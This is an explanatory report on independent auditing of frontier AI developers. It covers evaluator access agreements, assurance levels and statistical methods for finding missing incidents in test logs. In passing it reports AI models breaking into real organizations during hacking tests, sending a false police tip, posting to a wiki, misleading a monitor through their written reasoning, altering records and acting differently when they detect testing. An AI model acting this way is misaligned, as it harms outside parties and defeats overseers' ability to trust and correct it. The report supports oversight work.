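On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic was the first to do so. In October it gave its six METR evaluators office space and company hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague.

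Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the limits of the arrangement between Anthropic and six METR evaluators. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when they really matter. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. The six work separately from the rest of METR, so colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see their material.

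These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Readers who see "independently evaluated by" in an Anthropic document should therefore ask which tier the evaluator was in.

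OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In the table, "reinforcement learning run" means a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success.

| Arrangement | Subject | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | No customer data, legal advice or, normally, model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can redact set categories |
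| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; approved staff; OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with access on agreed terms | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
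| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which neither company has defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Under the November terms, OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Anthropic has less control over timing because METR needs no approval to publish, but Anthropic's review for redactions could still take weeks if nobody sets a deadline.

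Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The benefit is that OpenAI has to answer for any statement it attests to, which it would not have to do for an employee's casual remark. But OpenAI can also keep an awkward remark out of a report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

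Several researchers said the agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

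Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read the article's tone with care. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

Approved lists matter more when employees have reason to be nervous. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with the report on Hugging Face and saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to after Altman's public commitment.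 Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other staff may now say less to an assessor, which an access agreement cannot easily fix.

Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as a compliance audit would. METR's work at Anthropic can cover the company's practices. However, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that six researchers at an AI company will see only a small part of its output.

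### How much assurance each arrangement gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. Each higher level gives the auditor more access and leaves fewer claims to take on trust. Brundage's co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, so some of the organizations on this scale helped write it.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
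|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs; safety documents; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
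| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; the right to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the computer systems; short-notice inspections; several separate audit teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

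At AAL-1, Larkspur's auditor would run her own hacking tests and might discover that the model is more capable than the company believes. She would mostly accept Larkspur's description of its earlier test, so she could easily miss the lost transcripts. At AAL-2, she would repeat a sample of that test and read some of the logs, so she would have a good chance of discovering that transcripts are missing.

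An AAL-3 auditor would have been watching when the server crashed. She would also have a full account of Larkspur's computing power, so she could notice if staff had secretly rerun the test and hidden a worse score. At AAL-4, she would catch the second test even if staff had tampered with the records of computing power, because the hardware would produce evidence they couldn't alter unnoticed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both only with heavy investment.

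METR and Redwood's August investigation belongs at AAL-1. The transcripts, interviews and incident data resemble the evidence for AAL-2, but six days is too short for that level, OpenAI assembled all the data, and the investigators couldn't run the main model or examine the company's practices. The cost estimates also look low for incidents on this scale, because the free model access alone was worth as much as an entire AAL-1 audit.

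METR's arrangement at Anthropic has the access and freedom to publish that AAL-2 requires. It also meets one condition of AAL-3, that the money come from someone other than the audited company, but falls short of that level because Anthropic keeps some subjects closed and only one organization has this access. METR will reach AAL-2 in practice only if it uses the access to test Anthropic's claims directly, for example by repeating some of the company's evaluations. An evaluator with the same access who mostly reads the company's own risk reports would still be at AAL-1.

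Apollo's project at OpenAI comes close to AAL-2 on its narrow subject, since it will last four months and include training data, monitoring records and independent tests. Its conclusions about OpenAI as a whole could reach AAL-1 at most, because it does not cover the company's wider practices and OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview. METR's study of a single training run has the same limit. Transluce's six weeks with selected models fit AAL-1. Goodfire's work doesn't belong on the scale yet, because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, which is closer to engineering than to verification.

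### Who receives the report first

Auditors in Illinois will have a legal right to the material they need, which none of these evaluators has. The state's rules for getting the audit report to officials are weaker, because the developer receives it first and then has 30 days to send them its redacted copy. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer would receive an IVO's adequacy assessment at the same time.

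Suppose Larkspur's auditor delivers her report on the missing transcripts on 1 June 2029. Under the Illinois rule, Larkspur could repeat the lost runs, prepare an explanation and choose its redactions before the state sees anything on 1 July. This would have some benefits, because officials would learn of the problem and its solution together, and Larkspur could protect details that would help an attacker. But Larkspur could also redact the number of lost runs and the contractor's name, so that officials read only that some records were incomplete. Larkspur would have to justify its redactions, but officials would have to assess its reasons without seeing the redacted text. The Attorney General would probably need a formal investigation to get the full report.

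If the 30 days start when Larkspur receives the final report, any time it spends arguing with the auditor over drafts adds to the delay. The auditor hopes to win the following year's contract, so it has little reason to cut the argument short.

Simultaneous delivery would remove Larkspur's head start and its power to edit the government's copy. Larkspur could still influence the assessment earlier, by showing the IVO a favourable selection of evidence or disputing a draft. An IVO that wanted to keep Larkspur as a client might also warn it informally of the findings before delivery. The IVO has one good reason to resist, because its lead partner must sign a certificate of completeness, and a partner who had agreed to drop the missing transcripts would be signing a false statement.

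The federal route can also hurt honest developers, because a factual mistake could reach the government before the company can correct it. Brundage and colleagues would give companies set opportunities to correct errors and respond to preliminary conclusions, put their responses on the record, and send disputes over redaction to an arbitrator. A law could combine this with simultaneous delivery. Larkspur might get five working days to check the facts, and then Larkspur and the government would receive the final report on the same day, with Larkspur's comments attached. Trade secrets would then be redacted only from the public version.

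Officials would also need updates. METR and Redwood submitted their first draft to OpenAI on 1 August and published their report 25 days later. If they had also sent that draft to a government at the time, officials would have had an early account of the attack and a warning that the data was incomplete. But officials would not have known about the faked transcripts, which the investigators found two weeks later.

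## Checking records for accuracy and completeness

Once Larkspur's auditor can see the evidence, she has to find out whether the record is accurate and complete. To check accuracy, she picks a statement in the record and looks for the evidence behind it. That method can't reveal an omitted incident, because the record contains no statement about it. To check completeness, she has to start from evidence held elsewhere, such as a network log, and see whether the record accounts for it.

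### From the published claim back to the runs

Larkspur claims that its model solved 35 per cent of the hacking tasks. The auditor traces that figure to the score sheet, which lists 14 successes in 40 tasks, and then to the transcripts. She reads some of the recorded failures as well as the successes, since a success wrongly scored as a failure would make the model look safer. The eight tasks whose runs were lost need attention first, because the model would reach the 50 per cent threshold if it could solve six of them.

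*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide written by staff at the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and elsewhere, suggests also reading transcripts of runs that ended in a tool error or hit a limit, and of successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the model may have found a shortcut. The guide's worked example removes incomplete runs before the analysis starts, which makes sense for studying how often models refuse a task. But an auditor should count the runs before removing any, because filtering them first would have hidden every run that Larkspur lost.

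She then reruns part of the test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Some differences are normal because models don't respond identically each time. Suppose Larkspur counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and the model succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts at a particular task. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, so the model would fail the task in roughly one rerun in six even if Larkspur had reported the original result honestly. One changed result therefore means little, but if most of the changed results make the model look more dangerous than Larkspur reported, the auditor should suspect the original scoring.

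She also has to confirm that Larkspur tested the model it released. Developers produce many versions during training, and an early version's score may understate what the final one can do. While the auditor watches, Larkspur could use the kind of hash function that protects its logs to calculate a fingerprint of the tested model's weights, then compare it with the released model's. If the fingerprints differ, the reason may be harmless, such as compressing the model to make it cheaper to run, but the auditor would still rerun a selection of tasks on the released version. She should also compare the prompts, tools and safety filters, because identical weights can behave differently with a different set-up.

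The last step is to examine the reasoning from the score to the conclusion. According to the Frontier Model Forum, common faults include ignoring contrary results, assuming what the argument is supposed to prove, underestimating attackers, and treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

An auditor who only compares a report's numbers with transcripts can miss weak reasoning from sound evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but objected to the strength of the reasoning in several places. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the same model automating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section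 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted the main conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it disputed another conclusion, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum calls all of these checks confirmation, because the auditor works within the developer's own method. Confirmation can't fix a badly designed test. Larkspur tested its model with the safety filters on, so an exact rerun would produce the same reassuring score. An outside team that used its own methods might turn the filters off, or replace puzzle-like tasks with a realistic company network. That team's score could be much higher than 35 per cent even if Larkspur had recorded everything correctly, so the auditor should report the two results separately. Results from specialists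 who only add capacity to the developer's team need the same checks as the rest of the record.

### Looking for what the record leaves out

An auditor who checked only the entries on Larkspur's incident list would not find incidents missing from it. To find those, she has to compare the list with each source she can get that Larkspur's safety team didn't write.

| Outside evidence | What the auditor matches | What it can miss |
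|---|---|---|
| Computing and billing records | Machine time used, against the runs in the log | Runs on machines that another team or company paid for |
| Network logs | Connections from test machines, against permitted targets | Traffic through an approved service |
| Contractor's copies | The contractor's runs, crashes and faults, against the developer's | Problems that neither side noticed |
| Staff interviews | Events that people remember, against the incident list | Anything staff never saw or are afraid to mention |
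| Reports from victims and researchers | Dates and targets of attacks, against test runs | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Whistleblowers | A specific allegation, against the files | Problems known only to people who stay silent |

Suppose each of Larkspur's runs takes about three hours of machine time. The 200 runs in the log should have used about 600 hours, but the bill for that week shows 1,150. The extra 550 hours could cover more than 180 unrecorded runs. Larkspur may instead have used them for preparation or a different project, so the auditor asks for a list of the jobs that ran during those hours. If the list shows a second copy of the hacking test, Larkspur has to produce the results.

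Interviews work best before the auditor shows anyone the incident list. She can ask engineers which events worried them and then check whether any are missing from the list. Staff should also have a way to contact her without going through their managers.

Reports from victims are a weak check, since the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Even a victim that receives direct evidence may overlook it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on web pages. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic didn't discover that Claude had sent it until 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

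Outside researchers sometimes find incidents that both the developer and the victim have missed or kept quiet about. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that a group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI later confirmed the incident. The agents had been doing web research, so an auditor who searched only the records of hacking tests would have missed it.

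METR and Redwood Research used this outside-in method to test the data OpenAI gave them about the Hugging Face attack. They had a nearly complete copy of the agents' message board, so they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to the first set of transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 attack messages and traced 25 per cent. OpenAI later supplied a larger set of transcripts, which the investigators used to trace 93 of a new sample of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They probably identified the author of six more.

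The investigators had suspected that data was missing, and that test let them estimate how much. The result persuaded OpenAI to supply more. The tracing method also needed checking, because some of the apparent gaps were failures of the search. When OpenAI searched the first set more carefully for the same 15 messages, it found six, twice as many as the investigators had.

### Why a random sample misses rare incidents

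Auditors in other fields often check a random sample of records and draw conclusions about the rest. This works well for common faults. Larkspur lost the transcripts for one run in five, so an auditor who picked ten of its 200 runs at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one with no transcript.

Anthropic's July figures show what happens when the fault is rare. Six of the 141,006 runs it had searched involved attacks on real organizations. If an auditor had picked n of those N runs at random, each affected run would have had a chance of n/N of being in her sample. With k affected runs, her chance of picking at least one is approximately

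P = 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

For a sample of 1,000, this gives 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶, which is about 4 per cent. To find the sample she needs for a 95 per cent chance, she sets P to 0.95 and solves for n:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)) = 141,006 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) ≈ 55,400

At 15 minutes a transcript, reading that many would take one person nearly seven years. Even then she would probably not find every incident. Four of the six runs belonged to the attack on a single company, while each of the other two incidents involved only one run. If f is the fraction of runs in the sample, the chance of finding all three incidents is

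P(all three) = [1 − (1 − f)⁴] × f × f

With 55,400 runs, f is about 0.39, and the result is 0.86 × 0.39 × 0.39, or 13 per cent.

| Runs picked at random | Chance of at least one affected run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 137,400 | Almost 100% | 95% |

These figures help explain why the attacks went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that, before July, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

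Auditors also can't use a sample to find anything outside the set it comes from. The fourth incident was in transcripts that the July search had left out, so an auditor could have read all 141,006 runs and still missed it. Before sampling, the auditor has to check the list of runs against computing records or the contractor's logs.

### Targeted search and planted cases

To find rare events, the auditor has to search every run for the traces they leave. A break-in at an outside company requires a connection to an outside address, so a simple program can pick out the runs with such a connection. Anthropic's wider search in September began with a scan of this kind, which ruled out about 98 per cent of the transcripts, and Claude then read the rest.

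Each stage of a search can lose cases. If the first program catches 95 per cent of real incidents, an AI reader flags 90 per cent of those, and human reviewers confirm 95 per cent of the incidents it flags, the search finds only about 81 per cent of them (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95). When Anthropic investigated faults in its training environments, for example, it found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings.

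Auditors can measure the combined loss across all search stages by planting test cases. Someone outside the search team writes artificial transcripts of the kind of incident the auditor is looking for and mixes them with the real transcripts, without telling the searchers which are artificial. Afterwards, the auditor counts how many of the artificial transcripts came through every stage, then removes all of them so that no invented incident stays in the record.

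A perfect result justifies more confidence when more cases were planted. With 59 planted cases, a search that finds 95 per cent of cases has just under a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁹) of finding them all. If a search does find all 59, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that it finds at least 95 per cent of cases like these. Anthropic reported that its September search found the four known incidents again. This is a useful check, but four cases are too few to prove much, because a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

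The planted cases also need to be varied and difficult. A search might find every transcript in which a model writes that it is attacking a real company but miss those in which it writes that everything is simulated. Dubois and colleagues recommend artificial examples when real ones are rare. They also advise checking a selection of the transcripts that a search did not flag, since missed cases cannot be found among the flagged ones.

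### Estimating how many incidents are on neither list

Planted cases measure how well one search works. If the auditor has two separate lists of real incidents, she can also estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose Larkspur's internal list contains 40 incidents. The auditor searches without seeing the list and finds 25, of which 20 are on it. Larkspur had therefore found 20 of her 25, or 80 per cent. If it found the same share of all incidents, its 40 must be 80 per cent of the total, so there were about 50. In general, with n₁ incidents on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both:

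N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 25) / 20 = 50

The two lists together contain 45 different incidents (40 + 25 − 20), so about five are on neither.

The estimate assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. But both searches will probably find mostly obvious cases, such as an attack that crashed a server. The lists then overlap heavily, Larkspur's list looks more complete than it is, and the estimate is too low. The table shows how the same three numbers could arise if there were really 100 incidents.

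| | Obvious | Hard to spot | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| On Larkspur's list | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Found by the auditor | 19 | 6 | 25 |
| On both lists | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| On neither list | 0 | 55 | 55 |

In this case, 55 incidents are missing instead of five. If the auditor calculated each kind separately, she would get the right answers, (28 × 19) / 19 = 28 and (12 × 6) / 1 = 72. But the second estimate depends on a single shared incident, and would fall to 36 if there were two. She should treat 50 as a probable minimum, and search in a different way from Larkspur's staff. If they searched the transcripts, she could start from the network logs.

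### Letting AI models read the transcripts

No audit team can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so AI models will do most of the reading. Their accuracy depends heavily on what they have to find. Dubois and colleagues used a model to detect when other models had refused a hacking task. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled by hand, it chose the right one of four categories 99 per cent of the time. But refusals are common and usually easy to see, so this result is weak evidence of how well a model would find a rare, disguised attack.

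Anthropic's monitor did much worse when Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package, flagging only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When researchers removed the written reasoning that had misled the monitor and showed it only the prompts, actions and results, it flagged about 50 per cent.

Auditors should have the transcripts read both with and without the reasoning, and investigate when the answers differ. The reasoning can help a monitor detect harm. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, Anthropic thinks the same monitor would probably have found nothing if the model hadn't noticed and described the harm it was causing.

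AI reviewers also make simple mistakes. During the Hugging Face investigation, one agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which made their errors harder to find. METR expects that other errors remain, but it could not have covered so much material in the time available without the agents.

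False alarms are also a problem in hacking tests, where the model is supposed to attack things. According to The Record, Irregular complained that existing monitoring tools are poorly suited to evaluation logs. If a log reader wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless runs, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms in Anthropic's 141,006 runs, compared with six real cases. Telling the log reader which targets are permitted would remove many of these false alarms.

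The most basic objection to AI readers is that someone must check them, and if another AI does it, someone must check that one too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) replies that even imperfect reading provides valuable evidence at a reasonable cost. That is a good reason to use AI readers, but it doesn't show how far to trust them. Testing them on planted cases does more to answer the objection, because the auditor already knows the right answers and doesn't need another judge.

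Dubois and colleagues warn that AI judges sometimes favour their own work or that of similar models. Anthropic has also described cases of agents altering records and mislabelling a transcript. It would be safer to have AI models from at least two developers read the records, without letting any of them edit the evidence, and to have people read the original records of every serious case.

### When a model recognizes the test

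An accurate and complete record can still mislead if the model behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report in March was that this awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

The effect can also make a model look worse. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic put Mythos 5 through 150 simulated hacking exercises, and the model took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of them. In every one of those runs, it correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake, so it is hard to know what it would do to a real company. Anthropic accepts that it can't remove this complication from the results.

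An auditor can at least find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its score. Suppose Larkspur tests a model for deception and finds it in 5 of 100 runs. The auditor finds 60 transcripts in which the model mentions being tested. All five deceptive runs are among the other 40, a rate of 12.5 per cent. The published 5 per cent is accurate, but 12.5 per cent may be closer to the rate in real use. To find out, Larkspur would have to repeat the test in a more realistic setting and compare the results with records of ordinary use.

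This check works only if the model writes down any suspicion that it is being tested. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that its actions might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that it thought the situation was real.

### Signs of a bad record

Some features of a record should make an auditor look harder, although each can have an innocent explanation.

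- The run numbers have gaps, or a large test programme contains no crashed or abandoned runs.
- The record gives the number of transcripts searched but not the dates, models and kinds of test they came from.
- The conditions come from the prompt or the plan, and nobody measured them.
- Staff closed automated warnings without writing down why.
- The company discovers incidents mainly after outsiders have announced one.
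- The record describes what a model believed or intended, and the only evidence is what the model wrote.
- Every score is just below the threshold that would require extra safeguards.

Test results that fall just below a threshold need the most care. In Gujarat, pollution readings that clustered just under the legal limit turned out to be false, but an AI developer may have stopped training or added safeguards as its model approached the threshold. To help tell the difference, the auditor can look for earlier versions of the test, changes to the scoring rules and repeated runs.

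### "We found none" and "there were none"

An auditor who finds no unlisted incidents can rarely know that there were none, although Larkspur will want her to write that. Her opinion should state what she looked for, where she looked and how well her search worked, so that readers can judge how much weight to give the result.

| What the auditor did | What she can write | What the evidence doesn't support |
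|---|---|---|
| Read 1,000 of 141,006 runs, picked at random, and found nothing | "We found no affected runs in our sample. About 420 could remain undetected." | "Affected runs are extremely rare." |
| Searched every logged transcript with a method that found all 59 planted cases | "We searched all logged transcripts for break-ins at outside organizations and found none that Larkspur had not listed." | "There were no other break-ins." |
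| Compared all 200 run numbers with the transcripts | "The log lists 200 runs, and 40 of them have no transcript." | "Larkspur carried out only 200 runs." |
| Interviewed 11 engineers | "None of the 11 engineers we interviewed told us of another incident." | "Nobody at Larkspur knew of another incident." |

The figure of 420 comes from the sampling formula. If there were about 420 affected runs, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them one time in 20. The auditor can say there were none only if she has checked every item by a method that can't miss the fault. She can write that only 40 logged runs lack a transcript, for example, because she has checked all 200 numbers.

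The kind of event matters as much as the number. In September, Anthropic wrote that its wider search had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". In October it disclosed less serious ones, including the false police tip and a case in which a model had exploited a flaw on a university server. The September statement could still be correct because it excluded less severe cases, but a statement that there had been no other incidents would have been false.

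Readers also need to know what the auditor couldn't see and who controlled her report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provide a good model in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Before giving any findings, they explain that their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage but cut nothing, and that its comments led to small changes that did not alter their conclusions.

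For Larkspur, the central paragraph of an opinion might read:

> We searched every transcript that Larkspur logged from its hacking tests between 1 January and 30 June 2028 for unauthorized access to outside systems. The search found all 59 cases we had planted and two real incidents, both already on Larkspur's list. Larkspur could not give us network logs for March, so we could not check whether the transcripts for that month are complete. We did not search for other kinds of incident.

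Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions fail. Larkspur's auditor could write that her opinion no longer applies if anyone discovers hacking tests from that period that were missing from the log. A similar opinion on Anthropic's July count, with the same condition, would have lapsed in August, when staff found the transcripts that the search had missed.

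## Overseeing the verifier

Larkspur's auditor wrote in her audit opinion that her search had found all 59 planted cases. Readers can't tell whether she made those cases hard to find, or whether she planted 59 at all. An inspector could check her working papers, but then readers would have to trust the inspector. If someone must also check the inspector, it isn't obvious where the checking can stop.

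### Where the checking stops

Each check can be much smaller than the one before it. In the earlier example about reputation, Larkspur's auditor had a financial reason to be honest only if a lenient report had more than a 10 per cent chance of exposure. Suppose an inspector reopens one audit in five and recognizes 80 per cent of the lenient ones. The chance of exposure is then 16 per cent (0.2 × 0.8), which is above that threshold, although the inspector has redone only a fifth of the work. Someone else could check the inspector's work by reopening a few of those files each year.

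Even a small final check needs somebody to carry it out, usually a public authority that can demand files and withdraw licences. But this mostly leaves the same problem, because somebody then has to check the authority. In American accounting, a regulator inspects the auditors, the SEC oversees the regulator, Congress oversees the SEC, and voters choose Congress. Legal oversight ends with the voters, who can't judge whether an inspector read a transcript correctly.

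Verifiers could also check each other, with no overseer above them. Large American accounting firms did this until 2002. Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen, released a month after Enron's bankruptcy, found Andersen's quality controls sound. Firms that expect to be reviewed in turn have a reason to be lenient. Mutual checks work better when the two sides have different interests, as when AISI and Anthropic each analysed the same attack by Mythos 5.

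Under liability, courts make the final judgment on the verifier's work. Injured people have a strong reason to look for the verifier's mistakes, and they don't need its goodwill. However, they can sue only after the harm, and the judge will depend on expert witnesses, whom someone also has to assess. The verifier also can't pay more in damages than it owns. A firm with $20 million would lose no more over a $1 billion disaster than over a $20 million one, so liability gives it no extra reason to be careful about the larger one.

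Public evidence comes closest to ending the regress, because anyone who doubts the last checker can repeat the check. Larkspur's auditor could publish a fingerprint of her 59 invented transcripts before the search and the transcripts afterwards, provided they contained nothing dangerous. Readers could then count them and judge how difficult they were. But the real transcripts would stay secret, and publishing them wouldn't settle whether Larkspur's safeguards were good enough. Someone still has to decide who is fit to judge those questions.

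### Who may act as a verifier

A licence is a government's permission to do the work. Accreditation is a recognized body's confirmation that a firm meets a standard, and a firm may still be allowed to work without it.

The FRONTIER Act bill would license IVOs. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an applicant must submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe fixes and check that developers make them, any subcontractors, and its staff's technical qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary of Commerce must find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses meet the bill's safety benchmark.

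It is hard to see how any applicant could prove that today. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill, concedes that the necessary tests don't exist yet. A strict official might therefore license nobody, while a lenient one might accept any well-written plan. It would help if the official gave each applicant a set of records with known faults, such as 40 missing transcripts and a crash log on a contractor's machine, to see what the applicant finds. Under the bill, panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would also advise on granting and revoking licences.

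Some standards for assessors already exist. ISO, the international standards body, published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025 for organizations that certify companies' systems for managing AI. A certifier that meets it should be able to tell whether Larkspur has a procedure for reviewing tests, but may not be able to judge whether a hacking test is any good. ISO/IEC 17011 covers the bodies that accredit certifiers, and those bodies assess each other under international agreements.

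The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI, wrote AEF-1 for individual evaluations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, so it fits frontier testing more closely than the ISO standards do.

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that the bodies that would oversee assessors regularly test members' competence, keep public registers, investigate complaints and publish the results of disciplinary cases. Members would need insurance against claims once the market offers it. The most useful suggestion may be that membership agreements could let the overseer see information about members' clients. Without such a term, a confidentiality clause in Larkspur's contract could prevent an inspector from opening the auditor's file.

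Brundage and colleagues propose graded accreditation with endorsements for specialities. This would suit frontier AI, because a firm that is excellent at tests of hacking may know little about biological weapons. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

### The dispute over licences

Illinois licenses no AI auditors, so it has no licence to take away from one who does the job badly.

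Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would also not require evaluators to be licensed. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. It apparently could not refuse to register an incompetent evaluator.

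Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this omission "kind of wild", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock considers licensing a minimum requirement for an audit system, because unlicensed auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits. He still thought the draft fairly reasonable overall and preferred it to the FRONTIER Act on two points: it would employ auditors continuously and give them better access to information.

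The draft gives officials much less authority to write rules and shut down models, which Bullock suggested might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive branch to use that authority responsibly. The same worry applies to licences, because an administration that disliked a developer could refuse to license any verifier likely to clear its models.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised proposals on requirements for evaluators and said Anthropic was still working out how to prevent "evaluator shopping". He also wanted to make clearer that states could keep a role in setting evaluators' standards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objected that the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only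 source of information inside the company. If so, a poor evaluator would also weaken the emergency power, because the department would have little evidence to put before a judge.

Bullock calls licensing "the bare minimum", and it does seem necessary but not sufficient. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified, yet many reported false readings. An overseer can withdraw a verifier's licence, but won't know when to do so without inspecting the verifier's work.

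### Inspecting the work

An overseer can reopen a verifier's files, have someone else repeat the work, or publish how often each verifier gets things wrong. The FRONTIER Act provides for the first two. IVOs and developers would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for at least five years, and show both to the Under Secretary or the Attorney General on request. But the bill's section on verification does not require officials to inspect a set number of files each year.

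The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to repeat earlier work, check a developer's fixes, or examine new risks after an incident. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do them, so the original firm could confirm its own findings. Adding the words "from another IVO" would prevent this.

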